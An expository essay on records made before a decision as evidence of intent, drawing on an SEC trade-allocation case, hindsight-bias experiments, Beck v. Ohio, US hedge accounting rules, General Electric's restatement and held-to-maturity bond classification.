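# Records Made Before a Decision as Evidence of Intent in Auditing and in Accountability for Automated Decisions

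## What a record made before a decision can prove

A pre-commitment record describes a planned action, its purpose or the rule that will govern it, and is fixed before anyone knows the outcome. Auditors, courts and regulators use such records as evidence of what a person or organisation meant to do, because once people know how an action turned out, they can give almost any action a flattering purpose. For example, they can call a purchase an investment if its price rose and a hedge if it fell. A listener cannot tell from the explanation when its author thought of it. Accounting standards therefore require companies to document the purpose of certain hedging contracts on the day the hedge starts, and securities regulators expect some investment advisers to write down who will receive a trade before they place it. Some designers of AI agents (systems built on an AI model that act through software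 tools, such as by sending email or making payments) now want a similar record before an agent acts.

### An allocation in mind

As co-chief investment officer of the bond manager Western Asset Management, Kenneth Leech placed trades in bulk and assigned them to client portfolios later in the day. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused him in its *Complaint* (2024) of "cherry-picking", or steering the better trades to portfolios he favoured. According to the SEC (2026), he routinely waited to assign trades until futures markets were about to set their daily settlement prices, or had already set them, so that he could see how the trades were doing. The Los Angeles Times' *Bond trader at Pasadena firm shunted $600 million to favored portfolios* (2024) reported that the alleged first-day gains to one favoured strategy came to $600 million in less than three years. Leech's lawyer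 called the case unfounded.

Much of the dispute was over whether Leech had an allocation in mind when he placed his orders, usually starting at about five in the morning. In March 2024 he testified under oath that he did. Prosecutors said this was a lie, according to Stempel's Reuters report *Kenneth Leech, ancien gestionnaire vedette de fonds obligataires américains, plaide coupable d'entrave* (June 2026). Leech pleaded guilty that month, on the eve of his trial, to one count of obstruction over his testimony, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for June 2026* (2026), and prosecutors were to drop the fraud counts. No jury therefore decided whether he had cherry-picked. He later agreed to a $3 million penalty without admitting the SEC's allegations, and his former firm paid $100 million.

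A short document could have settled much of this. In 1995, SEC staff told the adviser SMC Capital on what terms it could combine several clients' orders into one. According to the National Law Review (2018), the adviser had to write an "Allocation Statement" before the trade, naming the participating accounts and the intended split, and then divide the executed trade accordingly. If the order was only partly filled, each account received its proportional share.

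An allocation statement is a pre-commitment record, and other documents in an adviser's files resemble it. A compliance officer's approval of the order is an authorisation record, which shows that a person or institution permitted a specified action before someone took it. The person who receives permission could have almost any motive. A declaration of intent is a narrower kind of pre-commitment record, in which the actor states beforehand what it is about to do and why. The broker's confirmation is an execution record, which sets down what the actor did and ideally comes from someone else. Leech's testimony in 2024 was a later explanation, given when he had long known the prices.

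An investigator compares the prior record with execution records, a process called reconciliation. The investigator has to match each planned trade to an executed one and each executed trade to a plan, because checking only the planned trades would miss any trade that had no plan. A mismatch between what the actor recorded beforehand and what the actor did is called a divergence, and it can have an innocent explanation. The 1995 letter from SEC staff gives the example of an adviser who discovers, after entering the order, that the security would be unsuitable for one of the named clients. SMC promised to explain any deviation in writing and to keep the explanations and the statements for at least five years.

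### What "intent" refers to

People who ask what someone intended may want to know different things. They may want to know what the responsible person wanted, such as whether an adviser hoped, when he placed an order, that the trade would go to a particular fund. They may need only the purpose he stated at the time. Or they may want to know what caused the action, such as whether the afternoon's settlement price actually determined where the trade went.

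What a person wants, what they declare and what causes the result can easily differ. In a careful and honest person they agree, so people don't usually separate them in ordinary speech. An adviser can write "client" beside an order while hoping for an excuse to keep it. Or the adviser can mean it, but the declaration plays no part in the result because a clerk who has never seen the adviser's list allocates the trades by rotation and happens to match it. In a large firm or a computer program, an outcome can have a definite cause even though no one person wanted it.

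A record made before a decision directly establishes what its author declared. It is only indirect evidence of what the author wanted, since the author may be lying, although a lie at that stage can hurt the person who tells it. For example, an adviser who writes "client" on an order gives up what may turn out to be the best trade of the day. The record is even weaker evidence of what caused the decision, because that depends on further evidence that someone or something acted on the record.

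### Ten trades

An example shows how much the timing of a record can matter. Suppose an adviser makes ten independent trades in a day, each as likely to gain as to lose, and labels each one "mine" or "the client's". By the close, every trade marked "mine" has gained and every trade marked "the client's" has lost. If he wrote the labels before trading and could not foresee prices, the chance of this pattern was (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. If he wrote them after the close, he could produce the pattern every day by choosing labels to match the results.

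Statisticians express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. Here the first hypothesis is that the adviser knew which trades would gain, and the rival is that he had no foresight. If the labels were fixed beforehand, the match had a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/1,024 under the rival, so the ratio is 1,024. An observer who initially put the odds of foreknowledge at 1 to 10,000 should now put them near 1 to 10. If the labels were fixed after the close, the match was certain under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and the observer's odds should not change.

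The figure of 1,024 comes from comparing perfect foresight with none. An adviser with real but modest skill, right on seven trades in ten, would match all ten labels with a probability of about 0.028, so the ratio in favour of that level of skill is about 29. If the labels are fixed afterwards, the ratio is again 1.

The argument also applies to purpose. A self-serving adviser who labels a losing trade "the client's" at the end of the day would write the same words whether he had first meant the trade for the client or for himself, so the label is not evidence of his original intent.

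Regulators have a further use for the same arithmetic. When nobody can prove the time at which the adviser wrote his labels, a match counts against him, because a late and self-serving labeller produces it with certainty and an early one without foresight produces it once in 1,024 days. The SEC's lawsuit put the probability that chance explained the differences in Leech's first-day returns at less than one in 1 trillion, as the Los Angeles Times reported. JD Supra describes the method in an earlier case. SEC economists found that trades allocated to an adviser's principal had an average one-day return of 6.28%, against -5.05% for trades allocated to others, and then ran one million random simulations of the allocation. They too arrived at less than one in one trillion. (A million simulations cannot by themselves resolve a probability that small, so the economists presumably extrapolated from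 the simulated distribution.)

Such a number rules out only random allocation. Leech's lawyer answered that the bond strategies differed fundamentally and that first-day performance was irrelevant to managing them. If so, an adviser might have good reasons to send different kinds of bond to different portfolios, and the first-day returns might differ even if he never looked at a price. Statistics on returns alone probably could not refute this reply. Allocation statements made before the orders would have been strong evidence for or against it.

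### Hindsight without dishonesty

The adviser who labels late in this example is cheating, but honest people also reconstruct the past to fit what happened, and so do the people who judge them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the standard experiments on this, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975). He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkas of Nepal, and four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.

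Fischhoff ran this design six times, on four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than uninformed students did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one run, the uninformed group put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while the group told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The reported outcome also changed how relevant students found particular facts. One group of uninformed students rated the relevance of the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at an average of 4.28 on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.78 among students told that the British had won and 4.11 among those told that the Gurkas had won.

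Fischhoff also tested whether students could set the outcome aside. He asked 80 others to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. He then asked 94 students to guess how uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and those who had received an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. He describes a last study more briefly. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the probability of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred, and lower ones to events that had not. Nobody, including the participants, could have detected the change without the original answers.

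The size of the effect in the 1975 design is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the outcome. They found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all comparisons. The two failures may not be independent, since both add a measure of depressive symptoms and state their null result in nearly the same sentence. The wider literature is more favourable. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the original paper, researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of settings,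 and other disciplines have implicated it in practical problems, including legal adjudication. Warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct how matters looked at the time might reduce it, and a document from that time is an obvious aid.

American judges had reached a similar view before the experiments. In *Beck v. Ohio* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a case that began in Cleveland in November 1961. Police officers without a warrant stopped William Beck in his car, arrested him, searched the car and found nothing of interest. At the police station they found slips from an illegal lottery under his sock, and an Ohio court convicted him of possessing them. The only witness at the hearing on the search was one of the arresting officers. He said that he knew Beck's face and gambling record and that someone had given him information, but he did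 not say who had given it or what it was.

The Court reversed the conviction. When police apply for a warrant, someone else judges their reasons before the arrest. When they arrest without one, their reasons are judged only afterwards, and the Court thought such a judgment "too likely to be subtly influenced by the familiar shortcomings of hindsight judgment". The officers did find the slips, but that did not justify the arrest. The Court was also willing to assume that they had acted in good faith, but held that good faith was not enough. *Beck* therefore turned on what facts the officers had at the moment of the arrest, not on what they wanted, and a warrant application would have recorded those facts before the search.

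The ruling still allowed for proof other than a warrant. The Court contrasted the evidence with that in *Draper v. United States*, an earlier case in which a known informer had described the suspect in detail and said he would return to Denver on one of two trains, which he did. Three justices dissented in *Beck*. Justice Harlan argued that if an informer had told the police where and when Beck would be, finding him there was enough evidence that the informer was reliable. This is the same reasoning as with the ten trades, and it is sound if the prediction was exact. But the majority found no testimony that any informer had named the time and place, so nobody could say how surprising it was to find Beck driving down that street.

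### How a prior record can mislead

A record with a genuine early date can still be poor evidence. Suppose an adviser writes out all 1,024 possible lists of labels, seals each in its own envelope and has a notary date every envelope before trading starts. After the close, he opens the one that fits and burns the rest. The date is correct and nobody has altered the contents, but he was certain to have a matching envelope whatever the market did. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, the same as if he had written the labels that evening. If he had sealed only *k* different lists, his chance of holding the right one without foresight would have been *k*/1,024, and the ratio for perfect foresight would be 1,024/*k*. An auditor who does not know *k* cannot calculate this ratio.

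A record made before a decision is also weaker evidence when its author already knows, or can learn, what the record will have to match. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines audits in which a company commits cryptographically to a machine-learning model and then proves to an auditor, without revealing the model, that it performs well on test data. In many such schemes, the company sees the test data before it commits to the model. The researchers constructed training data so that a model honestly trained on it passed the audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. A company could do this while committing to its model before the audit and keeping to that commitment. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly open to such attacks. Their remedy is to test on data independent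 of both the model and its training data.

An adviser with a tip can also write labels in advance that match the results. If he writes them at nine o'clock from news that becomes public at ten, the match at the close is good evidence of foreknowledge, but not of skill or an innocent plan. The record therefore has to be made before its author could know the outcome, which may be some time before the action.

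### Five conditions

To avoid these failures, a useful record needs proof of time and integrity. Proof of time means that someone other than the author can establish that the record existed before the author could know the outcome. Integrity means that nobody has altered the entries since the author wrote them. If the adviser can still edit an early label in the evening, that label is no better evidence than one written late.

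Completeness means that the record includes every relevant event or commitment. The adviser with the sealed envelopes violates it by showing one commitment and hiding 1,023. Missing entries also violate it. If an adviser leaves three of his ten trades unlabeled until the close, he needs luck on only the other seven, and the ratio drops from 1,024 to 128.

A record must also be specific enough that some later conduct could contradict it. The entry "for whichever account it suits" fits all 1,024 patterns, so it can never be wrong. If the wording fits *k* of the patterns, the ratio is 1,024/*k*, by the same arithmetic as for the envelopes. One vague record is therefore no stronger as evidence than *k* exact records of which the author shows only the one that matched.

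The remaining condition is that the record be linked to the action. It must identify the action precisely. If the adviser bought the same bond three times in a morning, he could later apply a label for "the bond purchase" to whichever purchase suited him, unless the record gave an order number or an exact time and amount. The recorded purpose must also have affected what happened. Reconciliation is of limited help in checking this, since the clerk who allocated by rotation would pass it. Where the record is a rule, cryptographers can sometimes prove that the committed rule produced a given decision. No comparable proof exists for a person's purpose, so investigators rely on patterns over many decisions.

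### Cryptographic tools for time and integrity

Engineers have good tools for meeting the conditions of time and integrity. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. The adviser can send an auditor the hash of his list in the morning and the list itself in the evening, and the auditor can recompute the hash to check that the list has not changed. A digital signature, made with the adviser's secret key, lets others confirm that the data came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered them since. Neither proves the time, because the adviser controls his own clock. For that he needs a trusted timestamp, in which an outside service adds the time to the hash and signs the two together. Where there are many entries, an append-only log can protect their order. In one common design, each new entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so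 a change to an old entry alters all the later hashes, and anyone who has kept a copy of a recent hash can detect the change.

A plain hash does not keep a message secret when there are few possible messages. A competitor who obtains the hash of the ten labels can almost instantly compute the hashes of all 1,024 possible lists and find the one that matches. A cryptographic commitment, a published value that fixes a secret message without revealing it, can prevent this. One way to make a commitment is to hash the message together with a long random number that the author discloses only at the end. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) state in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that such a scheme must be hiding, so that the published value reveals nothing about the message, and binding, so that the author cannot later open it to a different message. They point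 out that a party can use a commitment to prove that its message did not depend on information revealed only after the commitment.

The adviser with the envelopes could still run his scheme with all of this technology. He would publish 1,024 commitments, each hiding, binding and correctly timestamped, and open only one. An auditor who wants to stop him has to control how many commitments he may make, for instance by issuing a single numbered slot for each order and treating any slot he fails to open as a divergence. If he trades without requesting a slot, the log will have no record of the trade, and the auditor will find it only by comparing the log with the broker's list of executed trades.

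## Hedge accounting: documenting a contract's purpose on the day it starts

For about 25 years, US companies that want special accounting treatment for a hedge have had to document its purpose when the hedge starts. The record is usually an ordinary internal document, and the company's auditor reads it later.

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on an outside variable, such as an interest rate, an exchange rate or the price of oil. The parties normally pay little or nothing when they sign it. A company uses a derivative as a hedge when it expects gains and losses on the contract to offset those elsewhere in its business. RSM's *A guide to accounting for derivatives and hedge accounting* (2024) gives the common example of a company with a variable-rate loan that signs an interest-rate swap. Under the swap, the company pays a bank a fixed rate and receives a variable rate, which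 covers the interest it owes its lender. This in effect turns the loan into a fixed-rate one.

A company with no loan could sign the same swap to bet that rates will rise. The two contracts might be identical, so an accountant who wants to treat hedges differently from bets needs evidence outside the contract.

### A swap that loses 2 million dollars

Suppose a company borrows $50 million for five years at a variable rate, which starts at 5%. On the same day it signs a swap with a bank, under which it pays 5% on $50 million and receives the variable rate. Its net interest cost is now 5% whatever happens to rates, and after paying that interest it earns $10 million a year. At the end of the first year, the variable rate falls to 4% and stays there. For the remaining four years, the company will save $500,000 a year on the loan and pay the same amount to the bank under the swap. The swap has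 therefore lost $2 million in value, if we ignore tax and the discounting of future payments.

US rules require the company to carry the swap on its balance sheet at fair value, roughly the price it could sell the contract for. Unless it qualifies for hedge accounting, it must include each change in that value in the current year's profit. It doesn't revalue the loan, so the benefit of cheaper borrowing appears only as each year's interest falls due. Without hedge accounting, the company reports a profit of $8 million in the first year and $10.5 million in each of the next four.

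With hedge accounting, the company first records the $2 million loss in other comprehensive income, a separate part of shareholders' equity. It then moves $500,000 of the loss into profit each year, alongside the interest payments that the swap hedges, and reports a profit of $10 million every year. Total profit over the five years is the same as it would be without hedge accounting.

| Reported profit, $ million | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five-year total |
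|---|---|---|---|
| Rates fall to 4%, no hedge accounting | 8 | 10.5 | 50 |
| Rates fall to 4%, hedge accounting | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Rates rise to 6%, no hedge accounting | 12 | 9.5 | 50 |
| Rates rise to 6%, hedge accounting | 10 | 10 | 50 |

If a company could wait until the end of the first year to decide whether to designate the swap as a hedge, it would designate it if rates had fallen, and report $10 million instead of $8 million. If rates had risen, it would leave the swap undesignated and report $12 million. If rates were equally likely to rise or fall, its expected first-year profit would be $11 million, against $10 million for a company that always designated its swaps or never did. The extra million comes out of later years, but a company that signs new swaps every year can keep postponing the cost. Investors would also learn nothing about the swap's purpose from the designation,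 because the company would base it on how rates had moved.

### What the company must write down

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards, allows hedge accounting only if, when the hedge begins, the company formally documents the hedging relationship and its objective and strategy for managing the risk (ASC 815-20-25-3, reproduced in Deloitte's *Hedge Designation Documentation*). The company must identify the hedging instrument, the hedged item or transaction and the nature of the risk, and state how it will assess the hedge's effectiveness. The company in the example would name the swap, the interest payments on its $50 million loan and the risk that the loan's variable rate will change.

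FASB explains in the same paragraph that, without a record made at the time, a company could retroactively choose the hedged item, the hedged transaction or the method of assessment "to achieve a desired accounting result". FASB gave the same reason when it issued the original standard, Statement 133.

The method of assessment is on the list because a company can measure effectiveness in more than one way. It can compare the change in the derivative's value over a period with the change in the hedged item's value, or use regression to estimate how closely the two have moved together over many periods. A hedge might fail one test and pass the other, so a company free to choose later could pick the test its hedge had passed.

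Companies can also hedge transactions that have not happened yet, such as next quarter's sales, but the rules require more specific documentation for these. The company must state the expected timing and quantity, and describe the transaction precisely enough that anyone can tell, when a transaction occurs, whether it is the hedged one. A company may therefore hedge the first 15,000 units of a product it sells in a three-month period, but not the last 15,000, because nobody can identify those until the period has ended and the company knows the prices. Deloitte points out that a general risk policy is not enough, because the company must document each hedge individually.

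The company writes this record itself, and the paragraph does not require outside proof of the date, so a dishonest company could backdate the document. An auditor can compare it with records from other parties, such as the bank's confirmation of the swap and the loan agreement. The company must also assess at least every quarter whether the hedge works. These checks can expose a hedge that never offset anything, but they can't show when the company decided to call the contract a hedge.

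### Later deadlines and wider categories

In 2017 FASB relaxed some of the deadlines for hedge documentation. A public company may now finish its first numerical test of effectiveness after the hedge begins, but no later than the first quarterly assessment, provided it uses information from the start date. Private companies other than financial institutions need to document only the hedging relationship, the instrument, the hedged item and the risk on the first day. They have until their next financial statements are ready to be issued to document the method of assessment and complete the first test.

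Deloitte gives the example of a private piano manufacturer that signs a swap on 15 July and has its annual statements ready on 15 May. By then it must have completed assessments for 15 July, 30 September, 31 December and 31 March. PwC stresses that such a company must use the data relevant to each date, whenever it does the work. This rule keeps hindsight out of the figures but seems to leave some room for it in the choice of method, since the company could find out which test its hedge passes before it names one.

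FASB also makes a concession to private companies that hedge a variable-rate loan with a simple pay-fixed swap. Under its simplified hedge accounting approach, they may complete all the documentation by the time their first annual statements after the start of the hedge are ready. As the rule is written, the company with the $50 million loan could, if it were private, wait to see whether its swap had gained or lost before deciding to call it a hedge. FASB has thus accepted for these companies some of the risk that it describes in its own rule. The swap must closely match a particular loan, which limits the abuse, but a company with a matching loan can still choose between reporting $10 million and $12 million.

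The latest amendment, Accounting Standards Update (ASU) 2025-09, mainly changes what companies can hedge. FASB's *Derivatives and Hedging (Topic 815)* (2025) sets out five changes:

- Companies may hedge a group of forecast transactions whose risks are similar, where previously the transactions had to share the same risk.
- They may keep hedge accounting on "choose-your-rate" loans, which let the borrower switch between interest rates, when they make such a switch.
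- They may hedge one component of a commodity's price more often, including when they buy on the spot market and no contract specifies the component.
- They no longer have to apply a particular test to interest-rate swaps that include a written option.
- They must account differently for foreign-currency debt that serves both as a hedge and as a hedged item.

Public companies must apply the update to financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, and other organisations a year later, though all may adopt it early. The update still requires companies to document a hedge at inception. A company that hedges a group of transactions must now also record at the start how it will judge whether their risks are similar, and must end the hedging relationship if it later changes that method.

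### General Electric's commercial paper

General Electric (GE) used pay-fixed swaps on a very large scale. It funded many long-term loans and leases, often at fixed rates, by selling commercial paper, a form of unsecured debt that in GE's case matured in 270 days or less. As old paper matured, GE sold new paper at the market rate at the time. Its swaps therefore hedged interest on paper it had not yet issued. Under Statement 133, each future issue was a forecast transaction, which had to be probable and which GE had to describe specifically. The SEC's 2009 complaint against GE, which GE settled without admitting or denying the allegations, describes what followed.

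GE's hedge documentation divided the commercial paper it expected to issue into maturity "buckets" with fixed boundaries. For example, one bucket held paper that matured in 8 to 74 days, and GE hedged part of it with swaps that reset every 30 days. GE had set the boundaries based on its past issuance so that each bucket would hold more paper than the swaps assigned to it would cover. Its accounting followed these buckets until mid-2002.

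In the autumn of 2002, GE realised that for several periods in a row it had issued too little commercial paper in the 30-day buckets for US and Australian dollars, so some of its swaps were hedging paper that did not exist. The SEC attributed the shortfall to changes in the market and in GE's funding strategy, so it appears to have been innocent. Even so, a pattern of missed forecasts might disqualify a company from hedge accounting for similar transactions. In December, a senior accountant wrote, "Isn't this an extraordinarily big deal?"

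GE's staff first proposed to "borrow" paper from other buckets. The internal audit staff and the outside auditor rejected the idea because the documentation did not provide for it. The staff then found that a forecast transaction could occur up to 60 days late without counting as missed. This resolved the missed forecasts in US dollars but not those in Australian dollars. In early January 2003, an outside audit partner said that GE would still have to end hedge accounting for the part of the US hedges where the paper had come late. GE estimated that doing so would cause an immediate pre-tax charge of about $200 million.

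On the evening of 6 January, days before GE was due to report its results, its staff came up with a new method that let the boundaries of the buckets "float". Suppose, with invented figures, that GE had $10 billion of swaps on the 30-day bucket and had issued only $9 billion of paper maturing in 8 to 74 days. According to the table, it had fallen $1 billion short of its forecast. Under the new method, it could raise the upper limit from 74 days to 80, or as far as it needed to find another $1 billion. It would miss a forecast only if its total paper in a currency came to less than its total swaps in that currency. GE would also not know which interest payments it was hedging until it had made some of them, which is the same defect as hedging the last 15,000 units.

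GE told its auditors that the boundaries in the table had only been illustrative and that it had originally intended them to be flexible. The SEC alleged that the documentation contradicted this and that no other document from the time supported it. GE's own slides for a meeting with the auditors on 8 January listed among the risks that the method might not be specific enough, might not fit the documentation and might invite "second guessing". A hash of the original documentation would have matched throughout, because nobody had tampered with it. GE disputed only what the documentation meant, and because the table gave exact numbers of days, the SEC could argue that only one meaning was plausible.

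GE applied the floating buckets retroactively to January 2001 and so took no charge. On 17 January it announced earnings that exactly matched analysts' revised forecasts, and in March it stated in its annual report that no forecast transactions had failed to occur in 2002. The SEC calculated that GE had overstated its net income for the fourth quarter by about 5.4%. With the charge, GE would have missed the analysts' forecast by about 1.5 cents a share, its first miss since 1994.

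The outside auditor wrote to GE on 9 January with doubts about the new method, including whether it was specific enough, but seems to have eventually accepted the accounting. GE's *Form 10-K/A*, the amended annual report filed in January 2007, states that the company and its auditors had both concluded that the hedging programme complied with Statement 133. The SEC's accounting staff disagreed in December 2006, and GE restated its results without hedge accounting for any of these swaps.

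The restatement reduced net earnings by $328 million for 2001 and $1,169 million for 2002, then increased them by $325 million, $341 million and $358 million in the following three years. These amounts far exceed the $200 million charge because they cover the whole programme, including the period in which GE had followed its own table. As with the $2 million swap, the loss came early and was recovered later, though GE had not recovered all of it by the end of 2005. The net reduction over the five years was $473 million, out of about $77 billion of earnings.

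The SEC (2009) announced its lawsuit and the settlement on 4 August 2009. GE agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and consented to an injunction against further violations. The penalty also covered improper accounting for certain other swaps, locomotive sales and aircraft spare parts, so the share for the commercial paper is unknown. According to General Electric's *GE Announces SEC Settlement of 2002 & 2003 Accounting Issues* (2009), the complaint treated the commercial-paper accounting as an intentional violation. No court decided whether the violation was intentional or what GE had intended in 2001.

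### Sound hedges with defective paperwork

In General Electric's *GE reports strong fourth quarter and full year results 2006*, its finance chief, Keith Sherin, said that the company's hedges had fitted its risk policies and economic objectives but had not met the "technical requirements" of Statement 133. The restatement did not affect GE's cash flows. RSM's *FASB issues ASU on hedge accounting improvements* (2025) reports that other companies told FASB that hedge accounting was sometimes hard to obtain for highly effective hedges, and that investors got less useful information as a result.

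This objection has some force. A company that has truly fixed its interest cost, but has to report a loss of $2 million followed by four years of higher profit, gives investors a misleading picture of its risk. The other swaps in the SEC's complaint are perhaps a better example than the commercial paper. GE had accounted for them by a "shortcut", which allows a company to assume that a hedge is perfect and skip the periodic measurements. Some of these swaps included a fee at the start, which made them ineligible. GE realised this in early 2003 and stopped the practice, but left the accounting for the old swaps unchanged. When it finally corrected them in 2005, its total net earnings from 2001 to early 2005 rose by $381 million, although profits for individual quarters, which the error had kept smoother, moved sharply in both directions.

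In the commercial-paper case, too, GE's swaps may have been a real hedge, if GE had enough paper of other maturities to match them. But an auditor who accepted this argument would also have to accept it from a company that signed a swap as a bet and looked for a matching debt only after the swap lost money. A large borrower can nearly always find one. The auditor can measure how well the swap and the debt offset each other, but the result would be the same for both companies, and it wouldn't show whether either would have called the swap a hedge if the swap had made money. The objection therefore doesn't defeat FASB's original reason, even though some honest companies lose out.

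FASB has mostly responded by letting companies write more flexible plans in advance. For instance, a company that uses the shortcut may now name a fallback assessment method at the start and switch to it if the shortcut turns out to be inappropriate. GE's swaps with fees might have kept hedge accounting treatment under such a rule.

FASB has been much more reluctant to let companies fill in the plan later. During the work on ASU 2025-09, some banks that hedge interest on large pools of loans asked to keep hedge accounting if one of the risks in the pool stopped being similar to the rest, as long as enough suitable loans remained. FASB refused because the banks would have had to use hindsight to identify which transactions they had hedged, though it acknowledged that their accounts might not fully reflect how they managed risk. Some board members supported an exception, but the majority also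 argued that it went beyond the scope of the project and could delay the other changes.

The rule on choose-your-rate loans came out of a similar dispute. In 2019 FASB proposed to let a company identify a hedged transaction after it had occurred, even if the company had never documented the risk. Some commenters objected that this contradicted the core principles of hedge accounting. Under the much narrower final rule, a borrower may switch rates and keep its hedge accounting only if the loan agreement lists the new rate. If the borrower starts the hedge before it has the loan, it must write down the rates it expects the lender to offer. If it then takes out the loan at a rate it did not write down, it has missed its forecast.

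GE could have allowed itself some flexibility. Using the same reasoning as for the 15,000 units, it might have hedged the interest on the first $10 billion of paper issued each month, whatever its maturity, if the paper was similar enough to pass the other tests. GE wrote new documentation that took effect on 1 January 2007, and it believed this would let its swaps qualify from that date.

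## Bonds held to maturity: how auditors test a recorded intention

A hedge document records what a contract is for. US accounting rules give a company's plans a larger role when it owns bonds, because those plans determine the bonds' value on its balance sheet. Two banks can buy the same bond on the same day and, a year later, correctly report it at different values, one at 100 and the other at 85.

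A company that buys a debt security must place it in one of three categories, under the FASB rules reproduced in EY's *Certain investments in debt and equity securities* (2026). Trading securities are mainly those the company expects to sell soon. Held-to-maturity securities are those it has the "positive intent and ability" to keep until the issuer repays them. The rest are available for sale. Having no plan to sell is not enough to establish positive intent. A company lacks positive intent if it might sell because interest rates changed, it needed cash or a better investment came along. A company that is unsure of its intent must use another category.

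### A bond that falls from 100 to 85

Suppose a bank buys a ten-year government bond for 100, using 90 of its depositors' money and 10 of its shareholders'. The bond pays 3 a year and returns 100 at the end. A year later, investors can earn about 5.1% on new bonds with nine years to run, so they will pay only 85 for this one. If we ignore tax and the interest received so far, the bank's accounts look like this:

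| Category | Bond on the balance sheet | Shareholders' equity | Effect on the year's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held to maturity | 100 | 10 | none |
| Available for sale | 85 | -5 | none (the loss goes to other comprehensive income) |
| Trading | 85 | -5 | -15 |

The first row uses amortised cost, which is the purchase price adjusted gradually towards the amount the issuer will repay. A bond bought at 100 therefore stays recorded at 100. The argument for this is that the government will repay 100 whatever the price in between, so a bank that keeps the bond never has to accept 85.

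The loss is still real, because the bank earns about 2.1 a year less than a buyer of new bonds would, and nine years of that shortfall are worth about 15 today. If the bank has to pay its depositors more as market rates rise, the loss reduces its profits year by year. The bank must disclose the bonds' market value in its notes, so a careful reader can work out the lower figure for equity.

### An intention dated 31 July

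If a bank could classify its bonds at the end of the year, it would classify those that had lost value as held to maturity and the rest as available for sale. Requiring classification at purchase only partly prevents this, because a bank may later move a bond from available for sale to held to maturity. The loss up to the day of the move stays in equity, and the bank amortizes it over the bond's remaining life. Moving a bond when its price is 85 therefore protects the bank's equity only from further falls. If the bank could backdate the move to a day when the price was still 90, its equity would be 5 higher.

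The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and supervises many banks, ruled on a date of this kind in a *Decision of the Supervision Appeals Review Committee* (2025). An unnamed bank had moved bonds into the held-to-maturity category in 2022 and recorded the move as of 31 July. The earliest document to mention the move was the minutes of a 26 October board meeting. Minutes from 30 August covered the bank's capital but not its bonds. According to the examiners, the bank's reasons for picking 31 July were given in minutes from 29 November: interest rates on that date were close to the most advantageous of the quarter, and a valuation was available.

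The examiners disputed when the bank had decided to move the bonds, not whether it meant to hold them and was able to. The bank replied that it had formed the intention by July, that it had delayed because it was being careful with the figures, and that it had not yet filed its accounts for the quarter. The appeals committee acknowledged that intent seemed critical under the rule, but it found the earlier documents too vague and refused to overturn the October date. The bank may well have been telling the truth about July, but it would probably have discussed capital in August whether or not it planned to move any bonds, so the minutes of that discussion could not support its claim.

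### The evidence an auditor weighs

An early date does not prove that the bank meant what it wrote. Auditors of US public companies have to judge this under *AS 2501*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The standard has applied to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Auditing Accounting Estimates in the COVID 19 Environment* (2020). Paragraph 17 covers significant assumptions that depend on a company's intent and ability to carry out a course of action. The auditor should take into account the company's written plans, its stated reasons, its ability to act and its history of carrying out its stated intentions. The PCAOB does not rank or weight these factors.

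An auditor can compare a company's earlier declarations with what it did later. For example, he can list the bonds that a bank classified as held to maturity ten years ago and check the custodian's records to see how many it kept. But in most years the bank's intention is not tested. When rates are stable and deposits plentiful, a bank that would sell at the first sign of trouble keeps its bonds just as a determined one does. The likelihood ratio between the two is then 1, so ten quiet years add almost no evidence. The managers who built up the good record may also have left.

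Written plans, such as budgets and minutes, are useful because companies often write them for some other purpose, before they know what the auditor will ask. EY gives the example of a company with a $10 million security that matures in five years and an $8 million debt due in three. The company can't classify the security as held to maturity if it intends to sell it to repay the debt, so if it uses that classification, it should be able to show where else the $8 million will come from. A company also can't use the category if its policy is to consider every bond for sale two years before maturity. Plans mislead when a company writes them for the auditor, or so loosely that no later sale could contradict them.

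An auditor can check whether a bank's stated reasons are consistent. A bank that claims it will hold a convertible bond to maturity more or less contradicts itself, because it accepted a lower interest rate in return for the right to exchange the bond for shares. But a bank can easily give a plausible reason that may not be the real one. Kim, Kim and Ryan (2024), in *Banks' Motivations for Designating Securities as Held to Maturity*, compared banks under different capital rules. They concluded that banks put fixed-rate securities in the held-to-maturity category when this brings better accounting and capital treatment, not because they have a distinct economic reason to hold them.

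Despite that finding, the declarations may be true, because a bank that wants the favourable accounting may sincerely intend to keep its bonds to get it. But an auditor should doubt how long that intention would last once selling became worth more to the bank than the accounting.

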